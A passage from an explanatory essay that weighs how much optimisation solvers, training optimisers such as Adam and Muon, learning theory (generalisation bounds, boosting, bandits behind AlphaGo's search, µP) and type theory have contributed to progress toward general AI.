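Koch, Berthold and colleagues (2022) made a more careful measurement in *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020*. They ran commercial solvers from around 2001 and around 2020 on the same modern computer, counting only the fastest solver of each generation for each problem. On problems that both generations could finish within a day, better algorithms had made linear programming about 9 times faster and mixed-integer programming about 50 times faster. Hardware had become about 20 times faster over the same period, so the combined speedups were about 180-fold and 1,000-fold, respectively.

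The 50-fold gain leaves out the largest improvement. Every old solver failed to solve 149 of the 240 problems in a standard collection within 24 hours, while the new ones typically solved them in less than two minutes. There is no fair way to calculate a speedup for problems the old solvers did not solve. Koch and colleagues show that the average speedup is 37 if each failure counts as one hour, 335 if it counts as 24 hours, and 8,125 if it counts as 2,400 hours.

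This may explain why two estimates of earlier progress differ so much. Grace's estimate that speed doubled every year came from versions of the CPLEX solver released between 1991 and 2007. Sixteen doublings would make the last version about 65,000 times faster than the first. Koch and colleagues cite a study by Andrea Lodi that compared the same two versions, apparently on much the same problems, and found an average speedup of 68 times. The old version could solve only 15 per cent of the problems within the time limit, so the result depends heavily on how the analyst treats the other 85 per cent.

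Koch and colleagues say that competition between solver companies became fierce in the 2010s and that the companies tuned their programs on the standard test collections, which may exaggerate the recent gains in speed. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which also applies to language models tuned to their benchmarks.

Other evidence also suggests that algorithms mattered about as much as chips. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) describes an experiment in which Johannes Fichte, Markus Hecher and Stefan Szeider ran 2019 SAT solvers on computers from about 1999, and early-2000s solvers on 2019 computers. The two combinations solved similar numbers of problems. Progress has also continued. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) puts the total speedup of mixed-integer solvers since the early 2000s at between a thousandfold and a millionfold,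 including gains from hardware.

### How unevenly algorithms improve

In 2010 a panel of scientific advisers told the US president that in many areas better algorithms had contributed far more to performance than faster processors had. Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, traced the claim to data on linear solvers alone. To check how typical linear solvers were, they used 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers to reconstruct the history of 113 families of algorithms, each containing all the methods for one problem, such as sorting a list.

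Some optimisation researchers counted a new method as progress only if it needed fewer steps in the worst case as the problem grew. The speedup from such a method depends on the size of the problem. If an old method needs n steps and a new one needs log₂ n, the new one is 2 times faster for n = 4 (2 steps instead of 4) and 4 times faster for n = 16 (4 steps instead of 16). For n = 1,000,000, it is about 50,000 times faster.

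Nearly half of the families had improved little or not at all, while 14 per cent had improved by more than 1,000 per cent a year, usually because somebody had replaced a method whose number of steps grows exponentially with one whose number of steps grows much more slowly. The median family improved by 6 per cent a year for problems with a thousand items and by 28 per cent a year for problems with a billion. Only 18 per cent of families had improved faster than hardware at the smaller size, and 43 per cent at the larger. Improvements were rare and sudden, averaging only 1.44 per family after the first method.

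Sherry and Thompson covered only exact methods with a guaranteed answer, so their figures are weak evidence about neural networks, which offer no such guarantee. One of their examples, though, is matrix multiplication, which takes up most of a network's computing time. Since 1990 mathematicians have had methods that multiply huge matrices in far fewer steps, but nobody uses them because they save time only on matrices too large to be practical. This theoretical progress has not made neural networks any faster.

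### What solver speed would have told a forecaster

A forecaster who had followed optimisation solvers since the 1990s would have been most excited around 2002, a decade before neural networks began to take over image recognition. Koch and colleagues cite a comparison in which CPLEX became about 12 times faster at mixed-integer problems between 1997 and 2002, or 64 per cent a year. Another comparison found a further speedup of 4.7 times by 2012, or about 17 per cent a year. The slowdown may be smaller than it looks, because the problem sets differed and both studies covered a single company's product. But in 2012 the forecaster would have found no sign in the solver record of the coming change in image recognition, or of the general-purpose language models that followed.

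Graphics processors helped neural networks more than they helped solvers. They made large networks practical because they are very good at multiplying tables of mostly nonzero numbers. The tables in solver problems consist almost entirely of zeros, and the fastest solvers work by skipping them. According to Koch and colleagues, none of the leading solvers used graphics processors as of 2020. That has begun to change for linear programs, but for most of the 2010s solvers gained little from the cheaper computing that drove AI. The forecaster in the earlier example, who thought fast solver progress slightly more likely if AGI was near, may have given that progress too much weight as evidence.

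Solvers have contributed to AI indirectly. Chip designers use SAT solvers to check circuits for errors, and every large model runs on such chips. A language model can also formulate a scheduling problem and pass it to a solver, so better solvers extend what the model can do. Both contributions are evidence that solver research is relevant to AGI, but neither makes solver speed a useful measure of how close AGI is.

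### From gradient descent to Adam

Training optimisers are much closer to the core of today's models. Training begins with a loss, a number that is high when the network's outputs are far from what the developers want. The gradient g lists the slope of the loss for each parameter, meaning how fast the loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly. Gradient descent moves every parameter w a small step downhill:

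w ← w − ηg,

where η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step.

Computing the exact gradient would require a pass through all the training data for each step. In 1951 the statisticians Herbert Robbins and Sutton Monro proved that a series of small corrections can reach the right setting of some quantity, such as a dose, even when every measurement of its effect is noisy. The corrections must shrink slowly enough that the process doesn't stall early, but quickly enough that the noise averages out. Stochastic gradient descent applies this idea to training by estimating the gradient at each step from a small random batch of examples. Thousands of these rough steps take about as much computation as a few exact ones.

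Rough steps tend to zigzag. In 1964 Boris Polyak proposed momentum, which keeps a running total m of past gradients and moves along that total:

m ← βm + g, then w ← w − ηm.

With β = 0.9, gradients that keep pointing the same way build up to steps ten times as large, while gradients that alternate in sign mostly cancel out.

Both methods use one learning rate for every parameter, although some parameters have far larger gradients than others. In 2011 John Duchi, Elad Hazan and Yoram Singer published AdaGrad, which gives each parameter its own step size. It adds up the squares of that parameter's past gradients and divides by the square root of the sum:

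s ← s + g², then w ← w − ηg/√s.

A parameter that matters only when a rare word appears has had few large gradients, so it gets a large update when the word does appear.

AdaGrad came from the theory of online convex problems. A function is convex if a straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph, so it has no separate valleys in which a search could get stuck. In each round of an online problem, the learner chooses parameter values and then sees a new convex loss function, which may otherwise be arbitrary. The learner's regret is its total loss minus the total loss of the best single choice in hindsight. Duchi, Hazan and Singer proved an upper limit on AdaGrad's regret that is especially low when most gradients are zero. A neural network's loss is not convex, so the proof doesn't apply, but AdaGrad works on neural networks anyway.

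Its weakness is that s can only grow, so in a long training run the steps may become too small. In 2014 Diederik Kingma and Jimmy Ba combined momentum with a version of AdaGrad that gradually forgets old gradients, and called it Adam:

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

w ← w − η m̂ / (√v̂ + ε).

The usual values of β₁ and β₂ are 0.9 and 0.999. Both averages start at zero, so they are too small at first. Adam corrects them at step t with m̂ = m/(1 − β₁ᵗ) and v̂ = v/(1 − β₂ᵗ). The tiny constant ε prevents division by zero.

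Suppose η is 0.1 and a parameter's first two gradients are 4 and 3. At the second step, AdaGrad's sum is 16 + 9 = 25, so it moves the parameter by 0.1 × 3/5 = 0.06. Adam's corrected averages are about 3.47 for the gradient and 12.50 for its square, so it moves the parameter by 0.1 × 3.47/3.54, about 0.098. The table also shows a second parameter whose gradients are a hundred times smaller.

| Rule | Second step, gradients 4 and 3 | Second step, gradients 0.04 and 0.03 |
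|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 0.3 | 0.003 |
| Momentum (β = 0.9) | 0.66 | 0.0066 |
| AdaGrad | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Adam | 0.098 | 0.098 |

The first two rules hardly move the second parameter. AdaGrad and Adam treat both parameters alike, which helps in a transformer, where gradients in different parts of the network can differ greatly in size. Language-model developers mostly came to use AdamW, a variant of Adam by Ilya Loshchilov and Frank Hutter that also shrinks every parameter slightly at each step.

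### A convex problem on which Adam fails

In 2018 Sashank Reddi, Satyen Kale and Sanjiv Kumar showed that Adam can fail on a simple convex problem. The learner chooses a number x between −1 and 1, and the losses cycle through 3x, −x and −x. These add up to x, so the best choice is −1. Gradient descent with step size η finds it, because each cycle lowers x by 3η and raises it by η twice.

After a few cycles of Adam with β₁ = 0 and β₂ = 0.1, the gradient of 3 moves x down by about 1.05η, because it immediately increases the average by which Adam divides. Its effect on that average fades quickly, so the two gradients of −1 move x up by about 0.76η and 0.97η. The net movement is upward, so x drifts to +1, the worst possible answer.

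Few people would set β₂ as low as 0.1, but Reddi and his co-authors proved that similar problems exist for any fixed settings in the usual range. They also found an error in the original proof that Adam works on convex problems, and offered a corrected version of Adam in which the divisor never shrinks. Developers mostly kept using Adam and AdamW because the failure rarely seemed to matter in real networks. The idea of scaling each parameter's step separately came from convex theory, but the theory's guarantees contributed little to Adam's success.

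### Muon and the claims of twofold speedups

Researchers have proposed many replacements for AdamW, the best known of which is Muon, introduced by Keller Jordan and others in 2024. Muon treats a layer's parameters as a matrix, whereas AdamW treats them as a list of separate numbers. Any matrix can be written as M = UΣVᵀ, a sum of simple patterns whose strengths are the diagonal entries of Σ. In the matrix of averaged gradients, a few patterns are usually much stronger than the rest and dominate the update. Muon makes all the strengths roughly equal so that the network also learns from the weaker patterns.

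Computing the patterns exactly would be slow. Muon instead scales the matrix down and applies this formula five times:

X ← 3.4445X − 4.7750(XXᵀ)X + 2.0315(XXᵀ)²X.

A pattern of strength 0.9 ends up at about 0.68 and one of strength 0.1 at about 0.71, so a ninefold difference almost disappears. The formula needs only matrix multiplication, which suits graphics processors.

Papers have claimed that Muon and at least six other methods train language models twice as fast as AdamW. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) noted in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* that developers had nonetheless adopted almost none of these methods for large models, though Kimi K2 used a variant of Muon. The team tested 11 optimisers, including AdamW, on models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters, and tuned each optimiser's settings, such as the learning rate, one at a time until no change helped.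 They defined speedup as the amount of data AdamW needs to reach a given loss, divided by the amount the other optimiser needs. If AdamW needs 13 billion tokens (fragments of text) and the other needs 10 billion, the speedup is 1.3.

No optimiser was more than 1.4 times as fast as well-tuned AdamW. Much of the difference from the published claims came from poor tuning of AdamW. Several earlier papers had taken their AdamW settings from the GPT-3 recipe. On a model with 100 million parameters, Wen and colleagues made AdamW up to twice as fast by changing only the learning rate in that recipe. Suppose that a well-tuned AdamW needs 10 billion tokens, a badly tuned one needs 20 billion, and a new optimiser that its inventors have tuned needs 9 billion. The reported speedup will be 2.2, but the real one is 1.1. Giving both optimisers the same settings doesn't make the comparison fair, because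 they need different ones. The best value for one setting, weight decay, was about 0.1 for AdamW and 0.6 for an optimiser called Lion.

The advantage also shrank as models grew. Muon's speedup was about 1.3 times or more on the smaller models but only 1.1 times at 1.2 billion parameters. At that size it no longer improved results on other tests, and the model averaged 67.15 per cent on ten question-answering and reasoning benchmarks with AdamW and 66.98 per cent with Muon. Inventors of optimisers usually test them on small models because large ones are expensive, so they measure the advantage where it is greatest. It is less clear why the advantage shrinks. Wen and colleagues fitted curves to 16 runs and predicted that Muon would be slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters, but that is a long extrapolation because they had trained no model of that size.

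### Results from 2026

Later studies disagree about what happens at larger scale. The survey *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026) says that the field cannot reliably predict from small models which optimiser will work best on a large one. Some optimisers may lose their advantage as models grow, and others may show one only in large models. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) reports that AdamW needs about 1.4 times as much computing as a new optimiser, ADANA, and that the gap widens with model size. The paper calls this a 40 per cent saving, but switching from AdamW to ADANA would cut computing by only about 29 per cent (1 − 1/1.4). ADANA's inventors reported this result, and the advantages inventors claim for their optimisers have often shrunk in independent tests.

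Akhtar, Nounou and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Muon Actually Win?*, trained very small language and image models with either Muon or AdamW. Muon had the lower test loss in all 20 paired runs when both optimisers saw the same data. With equal training time, Muon still did better on images, but AdamW did better on language, because computing Muon's updates took more than half the training time, compared with less than a tenth for AdamW's. This share is much smaller in large models with efficient software, and Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge that large-scale studies have found Muon efficient. They also found Muon harder to tune. With a group of settings chosen at random from 23, Muon's loss over the run was on average 13.7 per cent worse than with the best group, compared with 7.5 per cent for AdamW.

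A faster optimiser may not produce a better final model. In *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap*, Li, Gai and colleagues (2026) pretrained models of 30 to 600 million parameters with Muon or AdamW, then fine-tuned them on subjects such as mathematics and music. Muon always achieved the lower pretraining loss. But fine-tuning makes a model forget some of what it learned earlier, and with enough pretraining data, the AdamW models learned the new subject with less forgetting. On one collection of mathematics questions, AdamW overtook Muon at 320 pretraining tokens per parameter for the smallest models and at only 10 for the largest. Developers nearly always train their models further after pretraining, so choosing an optimiser by pretraining loss, the measure most optimiser papers report, can lead them to pick the worse one.

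### Necessary, but nearly constant

*Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers* (2026) helps to show how small the recent gains are. It expresses each optimiser's advantage over AdamW as the increase in model size or data that would have the same effect on the loss. The factor for model size stayed close to one, so a better optimiser acts mainly like extra data. A speedup of 1.1 is therefore worth about 10 per cent more training text. Developers would welcome that on an expensive run, but it is a small part of overall algorithmic progress in language models.

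These comparisons measure only what the newest optimisers add to AdamW, not what the field contributed in the sixty years before it. Without gradient descent on small batches, nobody could train a network with billions of parameters on any affordable computer, and transformers generally train much worse with the plain form of that method than with Adam. Judged by how much today's models depend on it, optimisation has contributed as much as any field on the complexity theorist's list.

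Most of what optimisation research has contributed was in place by 2014. AdamW remained the standard choice while language models went from GPT-3 to systems that write working software, so a forecaster who watched only optimisers would have seen almost no change. This may be largely because Adam was already good enough. If some later system has to learn continually from a few examples, as people do, current optimisers may be the bottleneck, and a new one could then matter far more than a speedup of 1.1 times would suggest.

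## What learning theory has contributed

Training lowers a network's loss on the examples it trains on, but developers want it to do well on examples it has never seen. Learning theory studies the gap between performance on the two. Its typical result is a bound on how much worse a program can do on new cases than on its training data. The bound tightens as the number of examples grows and loosens as the program gets more rules to choose from, because with enough rules one of them will fit the data by luck.

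### A bound for a finite list of rules

Suppose a program chooses a spam filter from a fixed list F, which contains |F| filters, after counting each filter's mistakes on n emails. For a single filter picked in advance, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance of a misleading count. The probability that the filter's true error rate exceeds its rate on the sample by more than t is at most exp(−2nt²). The probability that this happens to at least one filter on the list is at most |F| times as large. Setting that product equal to a small number δ and solving for t gives the bound. With probability at least 1 − δ, every filter on the list satisfies

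true error ≤ error on the sample + √[(ln |F| + ln(1/δ)) / 2n].

(The textbook by Hardt and Recht, *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), has a slightly looser version without the 2.)

With a million filters, 10,000 emails and δ = 0.05, the last term is √(16.8/20,000), or about 0.029. If the chosen filter misjudged 4 per cent of the sample, the program's owner can be 95 per cent confident that the filter will misjudge at most 6.9 per cent of new emails. A list of a trillion filters would raise the margin only from 2.9 to 3.9 percentage points, because the bound depends on the logarithm of the list's length. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this logarithm as "the price paid for searching over the class".

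*Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) points out that developers face the same problem whenever they test several finished models on held-out data and keep the best. With 20 models and 10,000 held-out examples, the margin of error is 1.7 points, so a lead of half a point may be luck.

The bound assumes that the new emails come from the same source as the sample, so it no longer applies if spammers change their methods. This matters for AGI, which has to cope with unfamiliar tasks. Nobody could have used bounds of this kind to predict whether a network that did well on ImageNet would also do well on pictures of diseased retinas.

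### From weak learners to boosting

In 1984 Leslie Valiant gave the field its standard definition of successful learning. A learner must find, with high probability and in a reasonable time, a rule whose error is as small as the user asks, whatever the distribution of examples. In *Thoughts on Hypothesis Boosting*, a class project, Michael Kearns (1988) considered a much weaker learner that only has to do slightly better than a coin toss on every distribution. He asked whether every problem with an efficient weak learner also has an efficient strong one that meets Valiant's definition, and called the answer "possibly of practical importance".

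The obvious approach of running the weak learner many times and letting the resulting rules vote can fail. In an example from Kearns, one type of case makes up 51 per cent of the positive examples, and a rare type makes up 1 per cent. His learner stops as soon as its rule gets noticeably more than half of the positive examples right, so at least 99 per cent of runs produce a rule that gets the rare type wrong. Adding more rules to the vote does not help, because nearly all of them get the rare type wrong too.

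In *The Strength of Weak Learnability*, Schapire (1990) proved that a learner that does only slightly better than chance can be made arbitrarily accurate by changing the examples between runs. The learner finds its first rule on the original mix of examples. It finds the second on a mix in which the first rule is right exactly half the time, so repeating that rule would do no better than chance. It finds the third only on examples where the first two disagree. The final prediction is the majority vote of the three rules. If each rule has an error rate of at most a on its own mix, the vote has an error rate of at most 3a² − 2a³ on the original mix.

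With a = 0.4, the vote's error is at most 35.2 per cent. Using such votes as the rules in a larger vote lowers this limit to 28.4 per cent, and the method can repeat the step. Six levels of voting lower the limit from 40 per cent to about 0.24 per cent, using up to 3⁶ = 729 weak rules.

AdaBoost, which Schapire and Yoav Freund introduced in 1995, was much more practical. It gives every training example a weight and raises the weights of the examples that the latest rule got wrong. Suppose a rule misjudges three of ten equally weighted examples, so its error rate ε is 0.3. Its vote in the final decision counts for

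α = ½ ln[(1 − ε)/ε] ≈ 0.42.

AdaBoost multiplies the weight of each misclassified example by e^α, about 1.53, and the weight of every other example by e^−α, about 0.65. The three hard examples now have as much total weight as the other seven, so the next rule must capture something new, as in Schapire's first method. If no rule's weighted error exceeds 40 per cent, the combined error on the training data after T rounds is at most exp(−0.02T). After 500 rounds, this bound is less than one mistake in 20,000 examples.

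Engineers soon found uses for boosting. In 2001 Paul Viola and Michael Jones built a fast face detector with AdaBoost, and similar detectors became common in digital cameras. Jerome Friedman and others reinterpreted boosting as a form of gradient descent that adds a whole rule at each step. This led to gradient-boosted decision trees, which are still a standard choice for tables of data such as credit records. *Computational Learning Theory*, a set of Oxford lecture notes, presents boosting as a prominent example of a theoretical question that led to very practical algorithms. That seems right, but boosting has had little to do with the general-purpose models, which are built by training one large network instead of combining many weak rules.

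### From slot machines to AlphaGo's search

The theory of multi-armed bandits contributed to one of the best-known systems in AI. In the bandit problem, a gambler faces several slot machines with unknown average payouts. Each pull of the machine that has paid best so far gives up a chance to learn whether another is better. Regret is the expected payout the gambler loses by not always pulling the best machine. Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins, the statistician whose work on noisy corrections led to stochastic gradient descent, showed that regret must grow at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of pulls.

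Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, showed that simple rules can keep regret to logarithmic growth from the start, for any payouts within a fixed range. With payouts between 0 and 1, their best-known rule, UCB1, tries each machine once and then always picks the one with the highest value of

average payout so far + √(2 ln N / n),

where N is the total number of pulls and n is the number on that machine. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty, and it comes from Hoeffding's inequality. For any given n, the chance that a machine's true average is higher than this total is at most 1/N⁴.

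Suppose that after 100 pulls, machine A has paid an average of 0.6 over 80 pulls and machine B has paid an average of 0.5 over 20. Their bonuses are 0.34 and 0.68, which bring their totals to 0.94 and 1.18, so UCB1 tries B. If B keeps paying badly, its average and its bonus both fall, and the gambler returns to A.

In 2006 Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári applied the UCB1 rule to game trees and called the method UCT. Chess programs depended on formulas for judging positions, but nobody had found a good one for Go. UCT treats choosing a move as choosing among slot machines, with one machine for each legal move. Starting from the current position, it uses UCB1 to choose moves until it reaches a position it has not stored. It adds that position to the tree, plays random moves to the end of the game, and records the winner at every position along the way. After thousands of games, the search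 has spent most of its time on the most promising moves.

The proof for slot machines did not apply directly, because a move's average result changes as the search finds better replies to it. Kocsis and Szepesvári proved that the chance of choosing a wrong move still approaches zero as the number of games grows. But Pierre-Arnaud Coquelin and Rémi Munos soon constructed trees on which UCT would take an extremely long time to find the best move. Go programs that used UCT quickly became much stronger than their predecessors, so Go positions evidently were not like those trees.

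AlphaGo used a variant in which a neural network first estimates how likely a strong player would be to choose each move. If P is that probability, N is the number of times the search has visited the position and n is the number of times it has tried the move, the bonus is

c × P × √N / (1 + n),

where c is a constant. Take c = 1 and N = 100. A move with P = 0.4 that the search has already tried 60 times gets a bonus of about 0.07, and one with P = 0.1 and only four tries gets 0.2. An untried move with P = 0.001 gets 0.01, so the search may never look at it. UCB1 would have to try every legal move at least once, and a Go position can have more than 300. The change made the search far more selective, but it replaced the logarithm on which the original proof depended.

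It is hard to tell how much the theory contributed to AlphaGo. Rémi Coulom's 2006 program Crazy Stone combined a growing tree with random games but chose moves by a different rule from UCT's. The developers of MoGo, an early UCT program, later got their best results with the exploration bonus set to zero, once they had other statistics to guide the search. Researchers might well have developed a similar search method by trial and error, though perhaps later.

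### Networks that fitted random labels

By the late 1990s, boosting often worked better than the standard analysis predicted. *The Boosting Approach to Machine Learning* (Schapire, 2002) describes an early bound on AdaBoost's error on new cases. The bound includes a term proportional to √(Td/m), where T is the number of rounds, d measures the richness of the weak rules and m is the number of training examples. Because this term grows with T, the bound implies that AdaBoost should overfit if run for too many rounds, fitting accidents of the training data and doing worse on new cases.

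Error on new cases sometimes rose, but in many experiments it did not, even after thousands of rounds of boosting. It could keep falling long after the program had stopped making mistakes on the training data. Schapire and others explained this by the margin of the vote, which measures how decisively the combined rules favor the correct answer on each training example. Further rounds can widen the margins even when no training mistakes remain. This explanation is incomplete, because the statistician Leo Breiman found cases in which a classifier with better margins did worse on new data.

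Neural networks presented the same puzzle on a larger scale. A network with a million parameters, each stored in 16 bits, can represent at most 2^16,000,000 functions. The natural logarithm of that number is about 11 million. With 50,000 training pictures, the bound for a finite list gives a margin of about 1,050 percentage points, which is useless because an error rate cannot exceed 100 per cent. Reducing the margin to ten points would take about 550 million pictures. Networks of this size did well with far less data, so many theorists hoped that a better measure of richness would show them to be simpler than their parameter counts suggest.

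In 2017 Chiyuan Zhang, Samy Bengio, Moritz Hardt, Benjamin Recht and Oriol Vinyals tested how much ordinary image-recognition networks could fit. They trained the networks on standard collections of labelled pictures, but replaced the labels with random ones, so that a picture of a frog might be labelled "truck". On CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training pictures in ten categories, the networks learned every random label. There was no pattern to find, so they could only have memorised the labels, and they did no better than chance on new pictures.

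This is a problem for any bound that depends only on the network's design and the number of examples, because such a bound must also hold when the labels are random. A network trained on random labels makes no errors on its training pictures but is wrong about 90 per cent of the time on new ones, so the bound must allow a gap of at least 90 points. It must then allow the same gap for the true labels, even though networks trained on those did far better. The theorems remained correct, but they gave the same bound for a network that had learned to recognise frogs as for one that had memorised random labels. Zhang and his colleagues also found that common precautions against overfitting, such as keeping the parameters small, improved results somewhat but were not the main reason that networks did well on new pictures.

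Theorists responded with bounds that depend on the data or on the particular parameters that training finds. Some now give meaningful numbers, but developers rarely use them to choose a design. A partial exception is sharpness-aware minimisation, which Pierre Foret and colleagues introduced in 2020. It looks for parameters whose loss stays low when they change slightly, and Foret's team supported this aim with one of the newer bounds. The method improved many image classifiers, though it roughly doubles the computation at each training step.

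Pretraining has made it less pressing for developers to ask whether a model's performance on training data will carry over to unseen data. A language model may see most of its training text only once or a few times, so its loss on each new batch is already close to its loss on unseen text. Developers now worry more about how low that loss will go, which they predict by fitting curves to earlier training runs.

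Theorists still cannot fully explain why neural networks generalise. In *High-dimensional learning of narrow neural networks*, Cui (2024) quotes Breiman's question from the 1990s about why heavily parametrised networks do not overfit, and considers it still strikingly relevant.

### Tuning a small model to set up a large one

Theory has helped developers more with the humbler problem of choosing settings for very large training runs. The best learning rate for a small model is often wrong for a large one. When Yang, Hu and colleagues varied the width of a simple image classifier from 256 to 8,192 units per layer, the best learning rate shifted by about a factor of ten. Nobody can afford to find the right value by training a model with hundreds of billions of parameters dozens of times.

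Their paper, *Tensor Programs V* (2022), offers a remedy called the maximal update parametrisation, or µP, which came from pure theory. According to Microsoft's *µTransfer*, the researchers had earlier studied networks of infinite width and found a unique set of scaling rules under which every layer keeps learning as much as possible.

A unit in a hidden layer adds up signals from all n units in the layer before it. At the start of training the weights are random, so positive and negative terms largely cancel and the sum grows only in proportion to √n. The usual initial settings allow for this growth. But training changes the weights in a coordinated way, so the combined effect of the changes grows in proportion to n. Adam moves each weight by roughly the learning rate, whatever the size of the gradient. Widening the network from 256 to 4,096 units without changing the learning rate can therefore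 make one step change the signal in a hidden unit 16 times as much.

Dividing the learning rate by 16 everywhere would fix the hidden layers but harm the embedding, the table that gives each token its initial list of numbers. The network looks up these numbers without summing over the width, so the embedding needs about the same learning rate at every width. µP therefore divides Adam's learning rate by the width in the hidden and output layers but leaves it unchanged in the embedding. It also starts the output layer with smaller weights and scales down attention scores more strongly, because queries and keys become aligned during training. With these rules, a developer can tune a small model and copy the settings to a large one.

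The team tested this on BERT-large, a language model with 350 million parameters. They tried 256 combinations of settings on a model with 13 million parameters, training it each time for a tenth of the usual number of steps. Each trial used about 1/220 of the computation needed to train BERT-large, so the whole search used about as much as training it once. BERT-large trained with the chosen settings had a test loss of 1.683, compared with 1.731 for a well-tuned published version. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, it scored 87.0 per cent, compared with 86.3 per cent for the published version. When the team copied the settings without µP's rules, training failed.

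They then tuned a 40-million-parameter model and used its settings for a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion parameters. The search used 7 per cent as much compute as the final training run, and the result was comparable to the published GPT-3 model with 13 billion parameters. The team also reran the original 6.7-billion model for comparison, but the paper reports two flaws in that rerun. It used a different attention method from the µP model by mistake, and it ran at lower numerical precision. Some of the improvement may have come from those differences. The µP model also did worse than the rerun on one test when the prompt included examples, scoring 74.7 against 77.1 per cent.

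Settings that control overfitting, such as weight decay, did not transfer reliably in 2022. Later research has found other limits. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) cites evidence that the method works mainly early in training, and that longer runs need adjustments to weight decay. *Fast Learning Rate Transfer in Shallow Linear Networks at Growing Training Horizons* (2026) also treats longer training as a major challenge. *Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer* (2025) describes an artificial problem in which the best learning rate looked stable as the network grew but jumped at a width of 8,192, a change that a developer tuning on a narrower network could not have foreseen.

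Engineers still use µP. In *Summer-22B* (2026), a video model's settings carried over from 30 million to 1 billion parameters and from 1,000 to 100,000 training steps with little adjustment. The model's optimiser also constrained the weights geometrically, which may have helped over the longer training run. Other researchers have extended µP's rules to more optimisers and network designs, as *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026) recounts.

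In *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate*, Kalra and Barkeshli (2026) asked why µP works when training violates its assumptions. The derivation assumes that training takes few steps relative to the network's width and that changes in the weights line up fully with the signals they act on. Real runs take many steps, and the alignment is never complete. Kalra and Barkeshli identified four differences between µP and a standard design, trained transformers with all 16 combinations, and found that the embedding layer's learning rate explained nearly all of the benefit. Correcting that setting made hyperparameters transfer about as well in the standard design as in µP.

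The theory had still identified the crucial setting, even though it did not fully explain why the recipe worked. The standard design already divided every learning rate by the width, so it included the correction for hidden layers. Yang and colleagues had warned in 2022 that dividing the rate everywhere would leave a wide model's embedding almost untrained.

### Late and under other names

Some AI safety researchers argue that theory has had very little influence on what machine-learning systems can do. They point out that computer vision researchers spent much of the 1980s treating sight as a problem in applied mathematics, and that large data sets and computing power later brought the breakthroughs. They add that researchers still argue about why residual connections work, and publish new explanations of generalisation every year without settling the matter. Theorists who struggle to explain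 a success afterwards are unlikely to have predicted it.

The history of the transformer supports this view, since neither attention nor most later improvements to the design came from theory. Cui, a theorist, also describes machine learning as a branch of engineering that has historically advanced by trial and error.

A defender of theory can reply that people overlook its contributions because they arrive late and under other names. AlphaGo became famous as a triumph of neural networks, but its search rule descended from the paper on slot machines published 14 years earlier. Many people who use Adam know nothing about the convex theory behind its predecessor, AdaGrad. An engineer can install µP as a software package without reading a proof about infinite networks. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) credits the theory for µP, calling it "a notable achievement",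 but an outsider who read only model announcements would see no sign of that contribution.

The undercounting is probably real, but tracing an idea's origins can also exaggerate its importance. A developer can find a learning rate for a large model by fitting a curve to the best rates for several smaller ones. According to Kalra and Barkeshli, this is one of the two main approaches in practice, though it requires searches that use a lot of compute. In such cases, theory may have saved developers time and money without enabling anything they couldn't have done otherwise.

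Breiman listed four things that theory can offer: comfort that a method works, insight into why, innovation, and suggestions about what might work. Boosting was an innovation, since the proof contained a new algorithm. Theory's contributions to neural networks have mostly been suggestions. AlphaGo's programmers borrowed the form of the UCB1 rule, and developers use AdaGrad's scaling and µP in conditions that the original proofs don't cover. A good suggestion can be very valuable, but it needs an experiment to show that it works, so it often looks like a product of experimental research by the time anyone uses it.

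For a forecaster, predicting when theory will affect practice is harder than deciding how much credit it deserves. Seven years passed between Kearns's question and AdaBoost, but Yang and colleagues turned their theory of infinite networks into a tuning method within about two years. Proofs can also come after the practice they justify. *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* (2025) contains the first proof that the best learning rate approaches a constant as networks get wider. It appeared more than three years after the GPT-3 test and covers only linear networks, which are far simpler than any language model.

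## What type theory, neuroscience and physics have contributed

Optimisation and learning theory are closely related to machine learning, so they probably contributed something to today's models. The idea that a dozen fields matter about equally is harder to believe of more distant subjects. The complexity theorist named type theory but not the rest of the dozen. Neuroscience and physics are good candidates, because some of their contributions come from particular experiments and equations.

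### Proofs as programs

In ordinary programming, a type is a kind of value, such as a whole number or a piece of text. A type checker rejects a program that divides a number by a word. The logicians Haskell Curry and William Howard noticed that a type can also express a mathematical statement, and that a program of that type is a proof of the statement. A proof of "p and q" is a pair that contains a proof of p and a proof of q. A proof of "if p, then q" is a program that turns any proof of p into a proof of q.

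Lean, a proof assistant that Leonardo de Moura began developing at Microsoft in 2013, works this way. This line proves that if p and q are both true, then q and p are both true:

example (p q : Prop) : p ∧ q → q ∧ p := fun h => ⟨h.2, h.1⟩

The statement, or type, is p ∧ q → q ∧ p, where ∧ means "and". The program after := takes a proof h of "p and q" and returns its two parts in reverse order. If the program were ⟨h.1, h.2⟩, with the parts in their original order, Lean would reject the line because it has a proof of p where the type requires a proof of q.

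In Lean, a small program called the kernel mechanically checks every step of a proof, even one thousands of lines long, and rejects any proof with a gap. This makes Lean a good source of rewards for reinforcement learning. Rewarding correct final answers also rewards faulty arguments that happen to reach them, and many problems ask for a proof and have no final answer to check. Human graders can read proofs, but not millions of them, and they may miss mistakes in well-written ones.

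### AlphaProof at the 2024 olympiad

*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, a DeepMind system modelled on AlphaZero. AlphaProof searches through possible steps in a Lean proof the way AlphaZero searched through possible moves in a game, and a proof that Lean's kernel accepts counts as a win.

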